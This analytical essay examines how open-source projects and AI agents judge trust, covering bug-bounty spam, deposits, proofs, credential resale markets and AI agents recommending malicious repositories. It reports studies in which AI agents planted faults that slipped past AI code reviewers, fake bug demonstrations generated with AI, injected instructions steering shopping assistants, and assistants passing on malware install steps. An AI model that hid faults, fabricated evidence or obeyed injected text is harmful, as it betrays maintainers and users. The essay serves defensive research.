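Restricting entry is an easy decision for the second queue. For the first, it saves the project less than an hour for each good contribution it gives up, and more than half of that saving comes from having fewer good contributions to review. curl's reports went from more than 95% bad to mostly useful within a few months, so a restriction that makes sense when it is adopted may soon be a mistake.

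Friedman and Resnick's remedy would let projects worry less about banned people returning, but much of the slop doesn't seem to come from such people. The 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one. If each account belonged to a different person, and every project had banned that person after the first offence, the bans would have prevented at most 712 pull requests, or 40%.

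## The case for checking the work and requiring deposits

A ban does little to deter someone who sends one pull request and never comes back, and vouching takes up a maintainer's time before anyone knows whether the newcomer's work is good. Some people would therefore focus less on the sender's history and more on whether the work is good and what the sender loses if it isn't. A correct bug fix is still correct if it comes from an account opened that morning. Honest newcomers and useful AI agents would benefit most, since they may have good work to offer but no history to show.

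Many code reviewers already lean this way. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found them willing to review an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, and came with good evidence that it worked, and if a person would answer questions and maintain the code. For newcomers, they cared more about how the person took part in the review than about the person's profile. These are stated preferences, though, and a maintainer with a long backlog may act differently.

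### Tests and isolated execution

A test runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can prove that a fault exists or that one case works, but it reveals little about inputs that nobody tried.

Turso, a company that is rewriting the widely used database SQLite, tests its software with programs that generate inputs and simulate failures. Costa's *The Wonders of AI* describes bugs that the simulator missed because they appeared only in databases larger than one gigabyte. The simulator caused so many failures that its databases never grew that large.

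Those were accidents, but someone who plants a fault on purpose can choose a case that tests will almost certainly miss. If the fault appears only when a 64-bit number has one particular value, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it.

Tests also have to finish before the harm is done. According to SLSA, TanStack's own tests detected a problem during the attack on the project, but the attackers had already published the malicious packages with a stolen token.

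Isolated execution means running a program in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine with no stored passwords or internet connection. An observer can see what the program does there, but it may behave differently elsewhere. The XZ Utils backdoor acted only inside the program that handles remote logins, so someone who compressed a few files with the library in a sandbox would have noticed nothing.

A sandbox is more dependable as a way to limit damage. If an AI agent always runs a stranger's program in a sandbox with no passwords in it, the program can't steal any. But many programs, such as bookkeeping tools that have to see the accounts, are useless without access to something valuable.

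### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input. The author uses a formal language to write a statement about a program, such as "for every list, the output is in ascending order", and a proof of it. A proof checker, such as Lean's, then verifies each step. If the checker works properly and accepts the proof, the statement is true whether an expert, a fraudster or an AI model wrote the proof.

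The proven statement may still be the wrong one. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies the example above, so the author must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, the program could sort the list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger, unless the statement forbids that. Someone therefore has to read the statement carefully, which is manageable for a sorting program but very hard for a web browser, because nobody has a complete description of what a browser should and shouldn't do.

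Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program produced a particular result on one run. *Verifiable Bug Bounties in the Age of AI slop* (Joseph, 2026) proposes using them for bug reports, so that researchers can prove their findings are valid before anyone spends hours reviewing them. Such a proof could cover the exact version of the software, which would stop a sender from secretly altering it first. A person would still have to decide whether the result was a bug.

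### Independent rebuilds

Most users install software that someone else has already compiled, and they can't easily read the compiled code. In an independent rebuild, another party compiles the same source code on its own machines and compares the result with the original build. If an attacker tampered with the original build, the two should differ.

The comparison is useful only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file. Many builds aren't, for instance because they record the time, so the files can differ even when nobody has tampered with either build. Somebody then has to find out whether the difference is harmless. Users can also install the rebuilder's version instead of the original. SLSA points out that this protects them from a compromised build system even without a comparison, but they have to trust the rebuilder.

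A rebuild that matches the package shows, like signed provenance, that the package came from that source, not that the source is safe. The parties also need to agree on which files count as the source. XZ Utils' release files contained a malicious build script that was missing from the public repository, so a rebuild from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor, but a rebuild from the repository would not have.

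### A minute to write, hours to review

All these checks still require a person to choose the tests, read the statement or explain the mismatch. Costa estimates that a bad submission takes perhaps a minute to generate, but takes Turso hours to read, understand and discuss. If each review takes two hours, a sender can create 120 hours of work in an hour, or three full weeks for one reviewer.

Turso used to pay $1,000 for reports of any bug that could corrupt data. People reporting a bug had to extend the company's simulator to demonstrate it, which kept the standard high for a while. Turso paid five people and later hired one of them. Then people began to generate their demonstrations with AI. One wrote garbage into a database file by hand and reported that the file was corrupt. Another altered Turso's source code to add the bug. Rerunning these demonstrations would only confirm the corruption,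 so a maintainer had to work out what was wrong with them.

Turso tried closing submissions from suspected bots automatically, but the bots opened new discussions asking for a manual inspection. The company ended the programme.

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, offers an explanation for the flood in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. He argues that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare because they took more work to write than to check. At Turso's price, such a report is worth $10 on average to its sender, who profits if it costs $1 to generate. If a reviewer's time costs $50 an hour and each report takes two hours to check, the company spends $10,000 on reviews for every real bug.

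Other programmes have also stopped paying or stopped accepting reports:

- Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme in October 2026, after invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.
- Decred, a cryptocurrency project, received ten times as many reports as a year earlier. It suspended its bounty until it finds a way to keep out spam.
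- ZCG, a committee that funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, closed its bounty but still accepts reports, as curl does. It explained that even a flawed report needs careful handling until somebody understands it.

### How well AI reviewers catch hidden faults

AI can also do the reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over from human reviewers. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, publishes instructions for AI agents that assess bug reports. The agent checks that the report concerns the right software and a serious enough problem, then reruns the sender's demonstration. It should reject a demonstration that starts from a state the real network could never reach. A similar rule could have excluded some of the reports that Turso received.

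AI reviewers can save a lot of time on careless work, but deliberately hidden faults are harder to spot. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) had AI coding agents create 208 security faults in copies of ten real software projects, nearly all written in Python. A working attack confirmed each fault, yet the altered projects still passed their own tests. Six AI reviewing systems then examined the changes, and a fault counted as caught only if the reviewer identified the actual danger.

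The systems caught between 42% and 79% of the faults when a single pull request contained the whole fault and nothing else. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. The range fell to between 29% and 69% when the faults were mixed with genuine improvements and the description plausibly covered both. In one case, a reviewer described the harmful changes accurately but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience.

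How a project organises its reviews also matters. Three systems using Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for faults spread over several pull requests, with 24 harmless requests in between. They caught 50% to 60% of the faults when they examined each request separately, but only 16% to 22% when they examined all of them together.

These models were weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, so a current reviewer may catch more. But attackers can also use better models, and they can privately test their work on a publicly available reviewer and submit only what gets past it, so the catch rate in practice could be lower than in the experiment.

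Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms. A reviewer that listed every conceivable danger in every change would have a high catch rate but be of little use. False alarms are a problem elsewhere. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026) reports that most of the vulnerabilities the foundation's agents flagged were not real, and people had to sort through them.

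*The End of Code Review* recommends using several reviewers, which may work better than using one if they make different mistakes. Claude Code with Haiku missed 33% of the simplest faults, and GitHub's Copilot with GPT-5.4 mini missed 36%. About 12% of those faults would get past both if their misses were independent, but the second reviewer would add almost nothing if it missed the same faults as the first.

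Evidence from academic reviewing suggests that AI reviewers are not very independent. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews of research papers were much more alike than human ones, and that authors could easily manipulate the AI reviewers' scores. Code differs from papers, but the concern still applies, especially when one family of models both writes and reviews the code. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges this risk and adds two others. A model may approve a change without reporting its uncertainty, and an attacker can put instructions to the reviewing model inside the code.

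### How large a deposit must be

Since checks will miss some faults, a project can also make senders put money at risk. Suppose a sender attaches a deposit, D, to a harmful submission. With probability p, the project catches the fault and keeps the deposit. Otherwise the sender gets the deposit back and gains G from the harm. The sender's expected profit is

(1 − p)G − pD

which is negative when

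D > G(1 − p)/p

The table shows the smallest deposit that deters someone who would gain $10,000. The last column shows an honest sender's expected loss per submission if the project wrongly penalises 2% of honest submissions.

| Chance of catching the fault | Deposit must exceed | Honest sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40,000 | $800 |
| 29%, the worst AI reviewer on faults mixed with genuine work | $24,483 | $490 |
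| 69%, the best AI reviewer on the same faults | $4,493 | $90 |
| 90% | $1,111 | $22 |
| 99% | $101 | $2 |

Deposits are therefore a poor substitute for good checking. A project that catches one fault in five would have to require a deposit of four times what the attacker stands to gain, and few honest people would pay that. Raising the catch rate to 90% makes the required deposit 36 times smaller. Isolation also helps by reducing G, the attacker's gain. If a sandbox limited G to $1,000, a deposit of just over $111 would be enough at a 90% catch rate.

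Stricter checking can also penalise more honest people. If a project caught 90% of harmful submissions but wrongly penalised 20% of honest ones, each honest sender would lose an average of $222. An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms should not decide alone who loses a deposit.

The project must also hold the money long enough for people to find faults. The XZ Utils backdoor became public five weeks after Jia Tan added it, so a project that returned deposits as soon as it accepted a change would have had no deposit left to keep. But holding $1,111 for a year costs the sender about $56 if the money could have earned 5%, which is more than the expected loss from wrongful penalties.

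A much smaller deposit is enough to deter people who send reports with little chance of winning. A sender who spends $1 on a report with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 expects to make $9. A $10 deposit makes this unprofitable if the sender loses it whenever the report is wrong. Cohen suggests about $100, with refunds for anyone who made an earnest mistake. But AI makes it easy to sound earnest, and if reviewers refunded the deposit on 95% of wrong reports, it would have to be more than $180.

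### Bug bounties that charge for reports

The bug bounty platforms Cantina and Sherlock both use deposits. The Ethereum Foundation instead charges a small fee, which it destroys, in Ethereum's currency, ether. The table compares their rules.

| Programme | What the sender pays | When the sender gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cantina | A deposit on some bounties, $100 in its example | If the report is valid, or wrong in an ordinary way |
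| Sherlock | A deposit | Not if the bug was publicly known or in an earlier audit |
| Ethereum Foundation | A small amount of ether | Never |

Cantina's *deposits for bounty submissions* also lists exaggerating severity as a reason to keep the deposit. This is sensible, since an exaggerated report can push a more urgent one down the queue.

Cantina's rule on AI is harder to defend. Senders forfeit the deposit for "low-effort or AI-generated" findings but get it back for valid ones, and a valid AI-generated report fits both descriptions. Cohen would let people use AI as much as they like if the bug is real. His rule seems better because reviewers can judge whether a bug is real more reliably than whether a person wrote the report, and because most of curl's good reports now involve AI.

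A deposit also gives the recipient a reason to reject good work. Cohen warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects and keep the fees, and a reader of his post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The Ethereum Foundation avoids the problem by destroying the fee, so it gains nothing from a rejection, but honest reporters always lose the fee, even when they are right.

None of the three seems to have published figures on whether charging improved the reports. On its submission form, the Ethereum Foundation still warns of delays because of a large increase in reports, but there might have been more without the fee. The case for deposits in bug reporting therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic.

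### Escrow and deposits between agents

Agents that sell services can use escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Under escrow, the seller in Tadelis's example who kept $15 and sent nothing would not have been paid. Sellers don't need savings to take part, because the money at risk is the buyer's payment. But someone has to decide whether the seller delivered, and a buyer may complain falsely. Escrow also limits the seller's loss to the price of the job, so the risk of losing a $100 payment won't deter a seller who could earn $10,000 by hiding a backdoor in the work.

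The ERC-8004 standard for AI agents also includes a planned registry of independent checks on their work. A validator might repeat the task with its own money at stake, or use a cryptographic proof or a secure chip to show that the right program ran. More valuable jobs would get stronger checks. This fits the deposit formula well, but the registry was not yet running when Xiong and colleagues collected their data, so they had no results to report.

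Repeating the task works well for a calculation with one right answer, but less well for a market forecast or legal advice, on which honest validators may disagree. If validators stake money on the verdict, that could encourage them to guess what the others will decide instead of judging the work. AgentValve puts earned trust at stake instead of a deposit and leaves the verdict to the buyer.

### Attackers with money and contributors without it

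A rich attacker can treat deposits as a business expense. Someone who keeps trying forfeits the deposit p/(1 − p) times, on average, for each success, where p is the chance of being caught. With a deposit of $1,111 and a 90% chance of being caught, that is nine lost deposits, or about $10,000, per success. That would hardly have deterred the group behind the axios attack, which went to great trouble to deceive one maintainer. At the same catch rate, the deposit would have to exceed $1.1 million to deter an attacker who gains $10 million from a success.

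Supporters of deposits have to concede this point. They can reply that the checks work equally well against the rich, since nobody can pay a proof checker to accept a false proof. The nine failures also give defenders nine chances to notice the attack. But this helps only if the catch rate really is 90%. Jia Tan spent more than two years on a single backdoor, and a patient attacker may need only one attempt.

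On the other hand, a student may be unable to spare $100 for even a few weeks, despite being almost certain to get it back. Friedman and Resnick's entry fee had the same flaw. A refundable deposit is fairer than a fee, but it still excludes people with no savings or no way to pay online.

Projects can reduce the harm by asking for deposits only when a mistake could do serious damage. A correction to the documentation doesn't need one, while a change to the login system might. They can also waive the deposit for people who have already done good work there. An existing member could put up the money for a newcomer. The member would lose it if the newcomer's work turned out to be malicious, and so would have a good reason to read the code before vouching for it.

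## Can credentials be kept from being sold, rented or stolen?

A member who puts up a deposit for a newcomer is counting on her to keep the account. If she sells it a week later, the buyer benefits from a promise made about someone else. Other credentials are just as easy to transfer. In the maximum-flow example, Ana's trust in Ben would pass to anyone who bought his account, and the score would stay the same. Anyone who controls a project's repository can use its signing identity, and anyone who can unlock Lena's phone can use her proof of personhood.

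Theft is easier to stop than sale or rental, because the owner wants to prevent it. An owner who sells or rents out a credential will help the buyer or renter get past the safeguards.

### Why a good name has a price

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. Clients can see how a name has performed but not whether it has changed owners. An owner leaving the business no longer needs a good name, but it would still attract clients for somebody else, so she sells it.

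Suppose good names are for sale, and clients look only at a name's last job, paying $100 if it went well and $60 if the name is new. A competent newcomer under a new name earns $60 on her first job and $100 on every later one, so buying a good name gains her $40 once. An incompetent newcomer who buys a good name also gains $40 on his first job, and when that job goes badly, he can buy another and gain $40 again. Both want to buy at any price below $40 and neither does above it, so no price attracts only the competent.

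Tadelis proved a more general version of this. If clients can't see changes of ownership, there is always an active market for names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. In his later model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. A good name is still evidence in these models, since clients would not otherwise pay extra for it, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if names couldn't change hands.

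Someone about to retire may have more reason to behave well on her last few jobs if she can sell her name afterwards. But Filipovich (2000) found that, in several model economies, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, Marvel and Ye (2008) found that owners who can sell their trademark recover its full value at the sale but earn a smaller premium for good work while they are active. Because people prefer to have money sooner, this delay leaves everyone in the model worse off.

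### What an account costs

Most online platforms ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards will receive these codes for a fee, letting customers open accounts in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks these fees for more than 500 platforms.

The index's researchers identified 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. A program collects prices and stock levels daily from a few of the largest, and the averages give more weight to offers with more stock, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. The table shows averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

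| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify and Grindr | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, so a buyer who wants to look local has to pay for a local number. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram.

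When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers. If a vendor charged $0.26 per attempt, successful or not, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a working account to about $1.24.

These are prices for opening new accounts, not for buying old ones. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, says that prices rise with an account's age but doesn't give figures. The cost of age alone can be estimated from the index. If money can earn 5% a year, a US account that a dealer opens for $0.26 and keeps for five years costs the dealer about $0.33. If the platform closes nine out of ten such accounts by then, each remaining account costs $3.32. Competition between dealers should keep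 the prices of old accounts fairly close to these amounts, plus the cost of keeping the accounts active.

Existing accounts are often listed at higher prices, but they usually come with followers as well as age. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for Facebook, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. More than 70% of the accounts whose profiles they could inspect were less than about three and a half years old. Sellers on underground markets also advertised whether an account was aged.

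Asking prices may be higher than what buyers pay, and GitHub is not among the five platforms. Still, an old account seems to cost a few dollars to produce and perhaps tens of dollars to buy. That is enough to discourage a spammer who expects to make a few cents from each account, but not someone who wants to plant a backdoor.

### Idena's hired humans

A phone number is weak evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Idena, a cryptocurrency project whose participants all solve puzzles during the same two minutes, used a much stronger test. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, studied the project's record from August 2019 to May 2022. Bots failed the puzzles during that period, so nearly every account had a different person behind it, though a few people were quick enough to run two or three.

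Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's rewards as a stake, and withdrawing the stake ended the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the account's private key, take the buyer's money and then withdraw the stake. Buyers therefore had little reason to trust a seller, especially when the account was old and had a large stake.

Operators got around this by hiring people instead of buying accounts. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests, or to find others who would, for payment in local currency. Some operators used altered software that hid the private key from the people solving the puzzles, so they had no copy to cheat with.

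In March 2021, Idena let accounts join pools openly. This spared operators the trouble of running separate software for every account, and it made the pools visible on Idena's blockchain. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator held the members' keys:

- Many accounts carried out the same transaction at the same moment or one after another.
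- Members sent the operator rewards that they had earned before joining the pool.
- The operator sent the pool's rewards to an exchange instead of sharing them out.

Every pool showed the first sign, and nearly all showed the other two. The researchers then grouped pools that had sent each other money, which left 23 separate operators. By May 2022 they controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest operators had about 19% of the accounts.

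This is strong evidence that the operators controlled the accounts. What the participants understood or earned is less clear, because operators paid them outside the blockchain. Some may have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid the technical work. The researchers doubt that many did, because they found no complaints or legal disputes about pay, and one operator posted a video of children taking part. Informed consent makes no difference to a service that relies on one account per person, since one operator still runs hundreds of accounts. The 40% may be too low, because the researchers didn't examine 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5% of the accounts.

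Idena was small, peaking at 15,778 accounts, and unlike GitHub, it paid people for having an account. But the study gives an idea of how little it costs an operator to hire real people. The median wage in Indonesia, where one large pool operated, was about $0.72 an hour, so half an hour every two weeks comes to about $9 a year.

### Resale of World ID

World scans irises instead of setting puzzles, and reports of a trade in its credentials began before its 2023 launch. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* covered allegations that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register. According to The Conversation, speculators allegedly persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their World IDs for cash. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a claim that the price was once $30.

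In April 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT accused Worldcoin of having a black market in verified accounts. The lowest price he found was $0.50, according to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users*. That is an asking price reported by a minor site, and it doesn't show that the account worked or that a buyer could use its World ID on other services.

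No public count exists of how many credentials have changed hands, but if 1% of World's roughly 18 million verified people sold theirs, that would be 180,000 credentials. In the earlier example of 800 honest contributors and 200 attackers, a limit of one account per person kept the odds that an account was honest at 4 to 1. If each attacker bought nine more credentials, the odds would fall to 0.4 to 1, the same as with no limit. Those 1,800 credentials would cost $54,000 at $30 each, but only $900 at $0.50 each.

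An owner can also rent out a credential without giving it to anyone. For example, a verified person could be paid to present a stranger's agent as her own through World's AgentKit. Similarly, Okta, which sells login software, describes Chinese-language "relay" services that already resell access to AI models. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie, but a check at registration doesn't prevent a verified customer from passing on other people's requests afterwards.

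### Agent identities that come with a transfer button

Owners of agents registered under ERC-8004 can openly transfer the agents' identity tokens. The contract stores ratings under the agent's number, not its owner's, so a buyer acquires them along with the identity. Xiong and colleagues note that the contract clears the agent's payment address when the token changes hands. This stops payments from going to the old owner but doesn't notify clients that someone else now runs the agent.

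Many transfers are innocent. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address, apparently to distribute them to users. The blockchain records every such transfer, so a client can check whether the ratings predate the current owner. But an owner can instead sell the private key to the wallet that holds the token, which gives the buyer control without recording a transfer.

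### What stops a thief and what stops a seller

The table shows how the main countermeasures work against theft and against a sale that the owner wants to make.

| Measure | Theft | Sale or rental by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that can't leave their hardware | Prevents copying | Owner can hand over the device or sign on request |
| Short expiry | Limits how long a stolen credential works | Owner can renew it for the buyer |
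| Repeated checks of the holder | Stops a thief who can't pass as the owner | Prevents a one-off sale, but not hiring the owner |
| Letting the original owner cancel the credential | Helps if she notices in time | Makes buyers wary, unless they control the key from the start |
| Public notice of ownership changes | Can alert the owner | Misses private sales |
| Resetting the record on transfer | Makes an official transfer useless to the thief | Misses private sales |

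Hardware keys protect well against someone who copies a password or token. They don't help as much once an attacker controls the owner's computer, as in the axios attack, because malware may be able to use the key without copying it. Making credentials expire quickly also does little to stop a fast attacker, and the people who hijacked TanStack's build process needed only six minutes.

Secure hardware can make renting easier. Someone could lock her key in a device that signs only votes for one candidate, then sell a buyer the guarantee that she can't vote otherwise. To counter this, cryptographers have designed a "proof of complete knowledge", which shows that whoever holds a key can use it for anything. If voters must provide one, the buyer has to rely on the seller's word. But as Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, such a proof doesn't show that the holder is the right person, and Idena's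 operators could have provided it.

Repeated checks do more than a single check to prevent sales. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World's description of its Orb check as "a one-time process". Biometric Update reported that Matt Moynahan criticised the system for this in 2026, though he runs GetReal, a security company that also works on detecting fake identities. According to Value the Markets, World has since introduced "human continuity", a feature that checks that the same person is present from one session to the next.

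World's white paper had earlier proposed a face check on the user's own phone, but acknowledged that this can't give complete assurance because the phone's owner might alter the software or the camera's input. Even a perfect check would only force the buyer to keep the seller available. In Idena, the right person turned up every time, but the operator still controlled the account. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would make it more expensive to hire people, but they would also annoy honest users and shut out some who can't respond quickly.

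Letting people replace their credentials discourages sales in much the same way as Idena's stake does. If a seller can go back to an Orb, get a new World ID and cancel the old one, the buyer may lose what he paid for. World planned such a feature, though Ohlhaver and colleagues believed it wasn't yet available in December 2023. An operator who pays people regularly faces less of this risk, because they would lose that income if they cancelled.

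Tadelis's result assumes that clients can't see a change of owner, but public notice would let them see it. *Observable Reputation Trading* models a market with visible changes of owner. Customers who see a new owner may leave, but in equilibrium good new owners buy from good old ones and keep the valuable customers. This is a good argument for showing an agent's clients when its identity changes hands, though it doesn't help when owners conceal the sale. For example, X has started to show which country an account comes from, and many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell ways to get around such labels.

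Resetting the record goes further, because an official buyer gets nothing but the name. Marvel and Ye's model gives this some support, since banning trademark sales in it makes people better off when entering the market is expensive. But the model's ban stops every sale, while an online reset gives sellers a reason to avoid it by handing over the password privately. A reset also penalises honest successors. If a maintainer retired and passed a library to a colleague, its users would lose years of useful evidence about the code. A registry could instead keep the old record visible and start a new one for whoever is now in charge.

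Idena's voting rules gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts were in it. By May 2022, people outside the pools had 27% of the accounts but 89% of the votes. This worked because operators had revealed their pools to save on running costs. If a service penalised pools more heavily, operators would have a reason to hide them again.

### How to find out whether a defence works

Test purchases would be the most direct evidence of whether a defence works. Researchers could buy several hundred credentials before and after a service introduces the defence, then record the price and how many still work after a month, as the Cambridge team did on a small scale with phone verifications. If the defence works, a usable credential should become much more expensive and stay that way.

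Changes in the law offer a similar test. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and the Cambridge researchers say their index can track the law's effects. Vendors stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025 because of a Russian ban on registering accounts for other people, but they kept selling verifications from other countries.

World could estimate how many credentials have been sold by inviting a random sample of holders back to an Orb at short notice and paying them for their time. The share who couldn't produce both the right iris and the right phone would be a rough upper limit on outright sales among those who came, since some would have lost their phones. Hired participants would still pass this test. Ohlhaver and colleagues found Idena's operators through public payments and simultaneous transactions, but an anonymous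 credential is designed to hide such links between accounts, so researchers would probably have to pose as customers and ask operators how many real people they can supply and at what price.

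## Do AI agents tell real track records from fabricated ones?

Even a credential that nobody has sold or stolen helps only if its reader interprets it correctly. Increasingly, that reader is an AI agent choosing a library, tool or shop for someone. In the earlier example, a two-year history of public work had a likelihood ratio of 20 when few attackers could fake one. An agent doesn't benefit from that evidence if it never opens the history, and it will accept fakes if it trusts any long history.

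### How FakeGit made new projects look old

*AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which makes a web browser for businesses, describes FakeGit, an operation that spreads malware through GitHub. Island confirmed about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 profiles, so most profiles had only one and banning a profile achieved little. More than 800 of the repositories were disguised as add-ons for AI agents, some as Skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task, and others as MCP servers, which connect an agent to a service such as Gmail.

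The attackers mostly gained credibility by imitating real projects and developers. One repository copied the name and description of awesome-claude-skills, a popular collection with more than 67,000 stars. The copy had 63 stars and 18 forks, enough to look like a small but established project. At July 2024 prices, 63 stars would have cost between $6 and $126, though Island doesn't say whether anybody bought them. Another project belonged to "Naveenkm007", whose profile closely imitated that of a real developer called Naveenkm07.

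Each project's README, the description on its front page, had instructions to download a ZIP file and run it. One project was advertised as having 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but its ZIP contained none of them. It contained a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and 300 kilobytes of scrambled code in a file named like an icon. Running the launcher started a series of steps that installed StealC, which steals passwords and active logins.

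In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, the developer Orchid (2026) describes coming across the same trick by accident while searching Bing for one of their own projects. Orchid found a copy with the same name, all the original commits, and Orchid listed as a contributor, because copying a project's commits also copies its listed contributors. The only new commit added a link to a ZIP file. Every few hours the attackers deleted that commit and pushed it again, which made the project look recently updated.

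Orchid then searched GitHub's public activity records and found about 10,000 repositories that fitted this pattern. Their ZIP files closely resemble FakeGit's, so the two counts probably overlap. VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners, found nothing when Orchid submitted a link to one of the files, but it detected a Trojan when Orchid submitted the file itself. An agent that checked only the link would therefore have missed the Trojan.

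Registries of agent tools made the projects look even better. Island found more than 600 listings for them on sites such as LobeHub, Glama and MCP Market, and some of the listings repeated the attackers' installation instructions. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the sites had picked up the projects automatically.

These listings can mislead an agent that counts sources. Suppose it starts with even odds that a tool is safe and gives each appearance of the tool a likelihood ratio of 2. Three independent appearances would raise the odds to 8 to 1. But if two of them are registries that copied the GitHub page, they add no evidence, and the odds should be 2 to 1.

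### Island's tests of Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT

Island asked Claude Code to find a free Skill for writing cinematic prompts and to explain how to install it. Claude searched the web, followed results through a marketplace and GitHub, and opened two matching repositories. It recommended the harmless one but offered the malicious one as an alternative. It also repeated the attackers' instructions, including the advice to click "Run anyway" if a security warning appeared. In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the malicious repository, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

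Gemini and ChatGPT were each asked for a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini recommended a FakeGit repository first. ChatGPT listed three options and called the same repository the best place to start.

That repository appears in Island's list with only five stars, so a faked reputation is unlikely to explain why two AI systems favoured it. They seem more likely to have favoured it because its name matched the request almost word for word. An attacker who picks a niche with few legitimate projects may not need a track record.

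These few demonstrations don't give a failure rate. Island doesn't state how many runs it made, and its prompts asked for things it knew the attackers were offering. None of the three systems ran the malware. They passed links or instructions to a user, who could still have noticed that something was wrong. The tests show that the same agent can catch a fake in one run and recommend it in the next. Island also counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but that isn't a count of victims, because attackers can download their own files.

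Island's second report, *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery* (Neely, 2026), published on October 13, 2026, describes a campaign that relied more on invented history. According to the report, the attackers gave 88 GitHub repositories fabricated development histories and used automated accounts to fork them. The software worked, but it depended on poisoned npm packages that gave the attackers remote access to the user's computer.

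One of the 88 was an integration for the online shop platform Shopify. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best options in a fresh, logged-out session, the malicious repository was among its top recommendations. Google's AI Overview also showed it. Island could not say which signal had caused the recommendation, or whether the attackers had been trying to influence AI systems, as Neely points out. To find out whether the invented history mattered, someone would have to offer the same project with and without it and see whether the recommendation changes.

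### Fake awards in a simulated market

Controlled experiments make this kind of comparison, though so far mostly with shops and restaurants instead of code. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI assistants buy meals or hire contractors for customers, and other AI agents represent the businesses. Each assistant had to find a business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

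The researchers then let a business add one of several kinds of manipulative text to its description:

- invented awards and certificates, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide
- invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings about food poisoning at competitors
- text disguised as instructions to the assistant, telling it to choose this business or avoid the others

The measure was how many of three possible payments the manipulative business received, averaged over five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made less than one payment on average, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more aggressive disguised instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. They often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used disguised instructions,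 and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or fake popularity.

The experiment does not show whether the stronger models recognised the awards as fake. A Michelin mention has no bearing on which restaurant sells the requested dish most cheaply, so an assistant should have ignored it even if it was real. The experiment included no genuine awards for comparison, and the assistants could not look awards up. An assistant that ignores every award will not be misled by fake ones, but it would be little use to a customer who wanted an excellent restaurant.

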